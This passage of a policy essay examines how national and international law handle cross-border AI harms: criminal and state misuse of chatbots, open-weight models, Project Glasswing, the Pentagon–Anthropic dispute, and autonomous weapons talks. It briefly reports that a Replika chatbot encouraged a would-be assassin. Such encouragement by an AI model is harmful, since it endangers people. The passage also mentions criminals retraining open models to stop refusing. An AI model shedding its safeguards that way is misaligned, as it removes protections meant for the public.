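The companies' summaries mention no charges in any of the four cases. Prosecutors may have acted later or in secret, but the only known penalty is losing access to a chatbot. A safe haven can't explain the lack of known charges in the ransomware case, because Britain has specialist cybercrime police and extradites suspects.

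These cases show that criminals use AI across borders, but not how often they do. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is one company's count of accounts, not of people or injuries.

### States and terrorists

Governments were probably behind some of the most serious hacking in these reports. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have compromised telecommunications companies and government databases. Its methods and targets resembled those of Chinese state hackers. In another case, North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes.

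Neither case fits the definition of malicious non-state use. Whether hackers work for a state affects the remedy, because a government won't extradite hackers it employs, and a state is more readily held responsible for its own agents than for private criminals. But state and criminal hackers are becoming harder to tell apart. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports Anthropic's finding that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is.

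The evidence of terrorist use is much thinner. The FBI called the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, an act of terrorism, and according to court documents, the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. That attack was domestic. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and was arrested in 2021 carrying a crossbow. A chatbot on the Replika app had encouraged him, and the judge found that this contributed to the crime. The court sentenced Chail but did not focus on Replika's liability.

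The greater fear is that a terrorist group will use AI to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted harmful activity. A blocked attempt shows that someone tried, but not that they belonged to a terrorist group or would have succeeded. No attack of this kind is known, so the fear rests mainly on what models can do. It may still justify strict rules, since a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

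### Why the victim's country struggles

Suppose a gang in country C uses a model from a company in country A to extort money from a hospital in country D. D's police first have to identify the gang, which has probably rented servers under false names and asked for payment in cryptocurrency. Anthropic says AI-written code also makes attribution harder, because the code's style reflects the model rather than the programmer.

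Krook examines a future version of this problem, in which an AI agent hires people through freelance websites to carry out parts of a crime. The workers may not know they are helping with a crime, and courts can't convict software. If the agent's user is anonymous, the police might find only an innocent courier. Krook would make users and hired workers liable without proof of intent where the risk is common knowledge, and would make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. These offences would help only in countries that adopt them, and the police would still have to identify the user.

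Jurisdiction is usually a smaller problem, since both D and C can claim the case. But extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so D's request may fail if C's computer crime law is out of date.

The best evidence may be in A, where the AI company holds the gang's prompts, payment details and login records. Even if the company wants to help, A's law may forbid it to hand over private messages without a local court order. D's justice ministry must then ask A's to obtain a court order for the records, which often takes months. By then the company may have deleted them, unless someone has asked it to preserve them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions a 30-day retention rule for customer data on that model, which Anthropic adopted partly to investigate misuse. Criminals work much faster than this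 legal process. In one of Anthropic's 2025 cases, malware reached a public scanning service within two hours of Claude generating the code.

Finally, D needs C to arrest the suspects. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. C could prosecute them at home, but its officials may take bribes from the gang, or may not bother if it attacks only foreigners. Other havens lack trained investigators.

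Nearly all of these obstacles are older than modern AI, and they would remain even if every country passed an excellent AI law. D can't protect its hospital alone, as critics of national governance argue, but for this kind of harm the problem is mostly weak police cooperation. AI regulation matters most in A, which could require the company to look for criminal customers and keep evidence.

### Bans, raids and treaties

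AI companies can act without any of these legal steps. When OpenAI or Anthropic closes an account, the ban applies in every country. Companies also share information without waiting for a treaty. For example, OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian group after a lead from WhatsApp.

Offenders can get around a ban by going elsewhere. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks stopped a North Korean hacking group before it sent Claude any prompts. The group's wider campaign continued without Claude and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims worldwide.

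Joint police operations can do more lasting damage. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs. Israel later arrested a man accused of writing software for the gang and extradited him to the United States. American prosecutors also charged LockBit's alleged leader, but he is a Russian citizen, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens. He is safe from an American court unless he leaves Russia. Police would need the same cooperation against a gang that used AI, although LockBit was not an AI case.

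The main treaty behind such cooperation is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Its parties must outlaw common computer crimes, preserve data quickly when another party asks, and keep a contact point open at all hours. These duties apply whether or not the criminal used AI. More than 75 countries have joined, including the United States, but Russia and China have not.

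Both signed a newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes and, according to the United Nations, creates the first global 24-hour network for countries to initiate cooperation. It could therefore connect D with havens that the Budapest Convention doesn't reach.

The UN convention is a long way from taking effect, however. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, says that 40 states must become parties first, and Viet Nam News reports that Viet Nam was only the third to ratify, in April 2026. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the text. Its absence matters because the leading American AI companies hold much of the evidence that other countries would want. Critics object that the treaty lets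 each government, including those with poor records, decide how to protect human rights. A repressive state could use a request for evidence to pursue a dissident abroad.

### When anyone can download the model

Account bans depend on a company being able to see what its users do. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer then has no account to close and no record of the prompts.

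National borders do little to limit criminal or terrorist use of models like Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its licence permits use, modification and distribution, TechInformed reports. According to Forkast, the model's files total 1.4 terabytes and people can run them on machines with no internet connection. The files would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running such a large model takes expensive hardware. A small gang would probably have to rent that hardware, which gives cloud companies some chance of noticing the misuse.

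Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to make it less useful to criminals by removing material related to cyberattacks from two stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability had developed from security material mixed in with general training data. Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the older K3 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

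Criminals can also choose a different model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Despite Moonshot's restraint, criminals could therefore still use a model that was slightly better at this task. Protection depends on the least careful developer whose open model is good enough to do harm.

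Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that nobody else reviews. Both points have some force. A hospital in D can use the model to test its own systems without permission from an American company. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and the hospital may not have the staff to find and repair them all.

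Export controls can do little about copies of AI models that people have already downloaded, but governments and companies can still affect how much time defenders have before strong hacking abilities reach everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

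### Who gets the head start

Anthropic tried to use that time for defence. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All 12 have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations received access, but Anthropic did not name them.

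The programme later became more international. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries that June. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reports that BT was the first British company to join publicly. A few unnamed Indian organisations also joined, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic declined to name the other new members, so outsiders cannot calculate the full breakdown by nationality.

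Outsiders benefit a good deal even without access. Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, many presumably in software used worldwide. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic in Nairobi that installs the update is safer too. A clinic that updates slowly may be at greater risk for a while, because criminals can study the repair to learn what the flaw was.

Anthropic's criteria also favour widely used software. It estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most members. A records system used only by Kenyan hospitals could not meet that standard, because Kenya has far fewer people. The standard makes sense for a company trying to protect as many people as possible with limited staff, but it leaves small countries to protect their own systems.

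Governments also had trouble getting access to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in April. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had to demand access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks relied on, while no European institution could see the findings. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the newer Mythos 5 by September, about three months after Anthropic had granted access, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that the agency still lacked the latest version. A small country's health ministry would probably have more trouble getting access than the EU, which had to negotiate for months.

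Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments could come to depend on American companies for cybersecurity. It recommends that middle powers bargain as a group, since AI companies want their trust and business. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced defensive tools, but about 200 had access to Mythos Preview in June.

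On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Americans abroad could have kept access. This was closer to a citizen-only framework than any AI law in force. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. The government withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

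### Copying the fight against money laundering

Money launderers also use havens, and governments put pressure on those havens in a way that could be extended to AI crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work, then publish their grades. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks become more cautious about dealing with listed countries, which gives those governments a reason to reform even though no treaty compels them.

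In an AI version, reviewers could grade how quickly a country preserves evidence for foreign police, and whether it prosecutes suspects it won't extradite. In countries with AI developers, they could also ask whether anyone tests open-weight models for dangerous abilities before release. They would judge results as well as laws, which is useful where a haven has good laws but ignores them.

FATF's record is mixed, though. It took Cambodia off the grey list in February 2023, and OpenAI was still finding scam operations there in 2026. FATF grades controls on money rather than fraud itself, but scammers have to launder what they steal. North Korea has been on the black list for years and still earns money from remote workers who use false identities. Powerful countries also have less to fear from a poor review. FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying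 who owns companies, but did not lead to a listing.

FATF also has a fairness problem, because its roughly 40 members set standards that some 200 countries and territories have committed to follow. Most of the governments it reviews therefore have little say in the rules, which violates the all-subjected principle. An AI body could avoid this by admitting every country it reviews, but havens would then help write the standards.

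The penalty would be the hardest part of FATF's system to copy. FATF's lists work because criminals and honest businesses alike need banks, and banks fear losing access to the dollar. A gang that has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the model's developer. Other countries could withhold AI services or chips from a haven, but the haven's hospitals and honest firms would suffer first. Peer review is more promising for police cooperation than for open-weight releases. A haven's government has trade and investment to lose, while reviewing open-weight releases would mean having to penalise China or the United States.

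## Military AI: the record of use and the talks on limits

To regulate military AI, a government has to restrain its own armed forces, whereas rules on faulty or criminal AI restrain other people. The limits would mostly benefit foreigners, some of whom the government may be fighting. Legislators have largely avoided imposing them, as the defence and federal exemptions in the European, Korean and American acts show. The victims' own government can do little about this with its own laws. An Iranian AI law, however strict, would not change how American commanders choose targets in Iran.

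Armed forces also keep most of the evidence secret. Officials confirm that their forces use AI but rarely say where, and reporters depend on anonymous sources. Outsiders can usually only infer how much software contributed to a particular death.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published the most detailed account of AI targeting in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

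If the reported error rate applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody has shown how many of them the army attacked. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but its figures don't separate civilians from fighters or show which strikes relied on AI.

In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, the legal scholar Irion (2026) also points to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after press reports about the calls. It said it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

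In Ukraine, AI mostly helps drones reach their targets. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones use image recognition to follow a target the pilot has already picked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the weapons used there "partially autonomous" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 by April 2025. Pilots watching live video steered most of these drones, so the figures provide little evidence about harm from AI.

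### Iran and the school in Minab

American officials have been more open about using AI in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, confirmed on March 11 that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data, though he did not name them. DefenseScoop reports that American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets, or over 450 a day. Cooper said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

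The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, helped select targets at this speed. It also raises the concern that officers who review each target may come to rely on the system too much. The pace of the campaign makes that a reasonable inference, but it doesn't establish that over-reliance caused any particular strike.

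The worst known strike on civilians came on the first morning. Missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents, according to Just Security. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Sources in a Washington Post investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave a similar account. Both newspapers relied on officials and others who described the findings privately, since the Pentagon had not published them.

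It is less clear whether AI played a part in the school strike in Minab. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that nobody had confirmed that it did. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and explains that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the complex in Minab was a fixed site.

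In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised CNN's interviews with three sources, who said that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials had ignored the alerts for "expediency". If they are right, people overrode a useful warning from the software. AI may still have contributed indirectly, by allowing so many strikes that staff felt they had no time for checks, but no public evidence shows that it did.

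### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The day before the war began, the US government cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. The dispute went to court, so the public record is unusually detailed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out what the two sides agree on. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how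 the Pentagon used the models and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic complained that the last contract language it received made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

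Amodei refused on February 26. He said current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help with research to improve them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. But he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

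Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in such decisions and was concerned only with two broad areas of use. The Pentagon's argument has some force. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and Erman and Furendal's objection to companies deciding for other people applies to them too. An elected government has a better claim to decide on behalf of Americans, but people abroad authorised neither the government nor the company.

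On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3. The statute at issue in California defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

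### Two courts, two statutes

The government relied on two statutes, which led to separate court cases. In the California case, the district court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. An under secretary called Anthropic an unacceptable risk on March 2, then wrote to Amodei two days later that the sides were "very close".

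The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where the judges refused in April to suspend the designation. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

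The appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

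The two cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether the military should accept the limits. Even the California ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy from a company that sets no limits. The Pentagon had already turned to OpenAI, which had to clarify within days that its contract would include safeguards, particularly on the surveillance of US citizens.

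### Whom the two limits covered

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons applied regardless of nationality. It would mainly have protected foreign civilians, since American forces do most of their fighting abroad. The surveillance limit covered only some people, and which people depended on the wording. The court order refers to mass surveillance "of Americans", while Amodei's statement refers to "domestic" mass surveillance.

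| Person | Limit on fully autonomous weapons | Limit on surveillance "of Americans" | Limit on "domestic" surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Foreign student in Ohio | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| American in Paris | Applies | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| French citizen in Paris | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

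The first wording resembles a citizen-only framework, and the second resembles a territorial rule. Neither is precise because, as an article in Lawfare points out, "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law.

Irion was the main critic to raise the position of people outside the United States. She argues that the focus on domestic surveillance "should unsettle the rest of the world", because American law already makes the same distinction between domestic and foreign communications. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects domestic communications against government searches, while a 2008 statute and an older executive order authorise the interception of foreigners' communications abroad. The Pentagon's preferred term, "all lawful uses", would therefore have given the French citizen no more protection than Anthropic's. Irion wants binding multilateral rules on AI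 surveillance. Until they exist, she thinks the EU should demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans have.

The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also argues that American assurances alone will not keep Europeans safe. It calls for verified commitments that bind both allies and adversaries. It cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans wanted humans to make the final decision on lethal force. The result suggests that a government answering only to Americans might still accept a limit that mostly protects foreigners.

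A serious argument for treating domestic surveillance as worse than foreign surveillance is that a government can arrest and prosecute its own people and use what it learns about them to stay in power. The United States has much less power over a French citizen in Paris. But the argument fails for people in a country the United States is bombing, where an intercepted call could lead to an air strike. Microsoft's rule against the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere shows that a company can set a limit that applies regardless of nationality, although Microsoft was refusing a foreign military and Anthropic would have had to refuse its own country's.

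### What the law of war already requires

The main reply is that the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already binds states, so foreigners in a war zone don't depend on AI statutes or company contracts for protection. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions. These rules apply to any weapon and protect civilians of any nationality. Much of this law is also customary, so it binds states that never ratified the treaties.

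The existing law of war is enough to identify a likely breach in Minab, without a rule specific to AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that would be true whether a person or a program had picked the target. States therefore already have rules that protect foreigners from military AI. Those rules are weak on what happens before a weapon enters service and after it kills the wrong people.

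**Weapons review.** Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether any new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal, but they don't have to publish the results. Nayak, Malik and colleagues write in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

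Software that recommends targets may also go unreviewed, because it is not clearly a weapon. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. These tests can reveal unreliable behaviour, but they don't determine whether a particular use of the model in combat would be lawful.

**Investigation.** The state that carried out a strike usually investigates it. Five months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to an Associated Press investigation described in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. By then Airwars, a research group that tracks civilian casualties, had published the names and ages of the dead. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the war,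 but that would expose its own commanders to prosecution too.

A prosecutor would also have trouble proving a crime. War crimes generally require intent or, on some views, recklessness, and a commander who trusted a faulty recommendation may have had neither. The state is still responsible because, as Nayak and colleagues explain, the acts of its armed forces count legally as its own, whether a human or a machine carried them out.

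Foreigners are least protected when it comes to compensation. Nayak and colleagues examined 11 state cyber operations and found that investigators could often name the responsible state, but that there were almost no legal consequences or compensation. Because the study covers only selected cyber operations, it doesn't show how often victims of air strikes receive anything. American law bars most of those victims from suing, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes injuries that occur abroad or in wartime combat. The military may offer a bereaved family money, but the family has no right to it.

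A state could fix much of this alone. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish summaries of its weapons reviews, set a deadline for releasing investigations into civilian deaths, and create a claims process open to foreigners. Nayak and colleagues make a similar point about their own proposals, one of which would require a legislature's approval before a state deploys autonomous cyber weapons against civilian types of target. National law can protect people abroad from military AI, but legislators would have to be willing to burden their own forces for people who can't vote for them.

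### Votes and summits

The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI by large majorities, but none of them is legally binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and another passed by 166 to 3 a year later. The United States opposed neither, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the next one in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which approved it by 156 to 5. A separate resolution on military AI more broadly passed by 159 to 2 in December 2024.

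A smaller group of countries has held summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with principles such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunction. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about three weeks before the war with Iran began. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

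Before the Spanish summit, the UN institute UNIDIR helped run five regional consultations. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that governments had made progress since 2024 on national strategies, legal reviews and rules for buying military AI. They shared several worries, including the spread of AI to armed groups and the risk of escalation between nuclear powers. They also agreed that principles needed to be turned into working procedures, and that companies had to be involved because their design choices shape what the military can do.

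However, Afina found that governments differ widely in capacity. Some lack the experts, data and infrastructure to assess military AI, so they could not easily review a system bought from abroad. Many states also preferred to negotiate at the UN rather than at separate summits. The consultations recorded what officials chose to say about their own countries, which is better evidence of their priorities than of how their armed forces behave.

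### The November 2026 conference

Countries have pursued binding limits mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts, which had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement. The group adopted a weakened report in September. The parties then met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

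States did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. This schedule misses a deadline set by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres (Mills, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, 2026).

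The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. According to Mills, Israel also opposed a binding treaty. Most of the participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

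Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical account of how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that mainly restated existing law, and later for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone from the draft by 3:30 a.m.

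The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ambassador's assessment is reasonable because the experts now have to produce a text. But any party, including the countries that weakened the mandate, can still refuse to adopt it in 2028.

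This outcome weakens the hope that international institutions will protect people whom national law neglects. The states least willing to limit their own forces through national law could also block limits in Geneva, because the convention gives each of them a veto. Løvold thinks governments that want real protection will have to look outside the convention. They could write a strict treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

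### What Washington and Beijing said

On November 20, a day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He was speaking after the two presidents met in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

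The Chinese account was more general. It said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

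The two countries had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version covers more, but "major military actions" could exclude a single drone strike, and a person who approves a target after 20 seconds arguably counts as involved. It might also require very little change, since Cooper had said in March that humans made every final decision in the Iran campaign, which included the strike on Minab.

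## Whether national rules reach abroad in practice

A rule on civilian AI can protect foreigners even if no one intended it to. If regulators in California or the EU make a company fix a dangerous model, the company will usually sell the fixed version in Nigeria too. This is the best argument against the claim that national governance fails people abroad. Whether it holds depends on how companies and other governments have responded to the rules. Military AI is a harder case, because few governments will restrain their own armed forces to protect foreigners.

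### One model for every market

Very few places outside the United States and China build the most capable models. The Silicon Continent newsletter article *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counts only three large foundation models from the EU in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Kenya and 15 other jurisdictions. According to published estimates, no company based in any of them had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, by July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fell short.

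A company trains an AI model once, and that training settles much of what the model can do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people may then produce them wherever the model is available. Companies also have a financial reason to keep a single version. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *The EU AI Act* that running different models for different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. A rule that changes the model itself should therefore protect people in every country, even if the government that wrote it meant to protect only its own people.

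Other duties are easier to limit to one market. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that a company can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum, because it has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part. Iradukunda argues that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is different, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and separate versions would cost too much. Both may be right about different duties. A hospital in Nairobi could get the same safer model as a hospital in Lyon, but not the full risk assessments that would help it decide how far to trust the model.

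### The two routes of the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two ways this happens. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe, and other states may use EU laws as templates for their own. The first requires a market that companies won't give up and a product that is hard to make in separate versions. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread both ways. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

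Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the AI Act would also spread by both routes. They thought large American companies with "high-risk" systems were particularly likely to apply its rules worldwide. Nobody can test that prediction yet because, according to the Ukrainian news site Ekonomichna Pravda (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027. The rules on AI-generated content and general-purpose models already apply, so they provide better evidence.

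The clearest case of a rule reaching abroad is the watermark in text written by Anthropic's Claude models. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required companies serving the EU to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that where several words would fit equally well, a secret key helps determine which one the model picks. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic says it is watermarking text to comply with the Act, and it is doing so worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. Without the Act, people in Kenya would probably not be getting watermarked text from Claude.

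The watermark gives them only limited protection. It works poorly on short passages, and a complete rewrite removes it. It can show that Claude was probably involved in a message, but not that the message is a fraud. A Kenyan newspaper would also need the detection tool, which Anthropic had promised but not released when it announced the watermark. Some users don't want the watermark at all. Slaughter and May reports anger that software might alter a text or mark a person's lightly edited work as a machine's. Anthropic is still looking at other approaches, so it could later confine the watermark to Europe.

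### The code of practice

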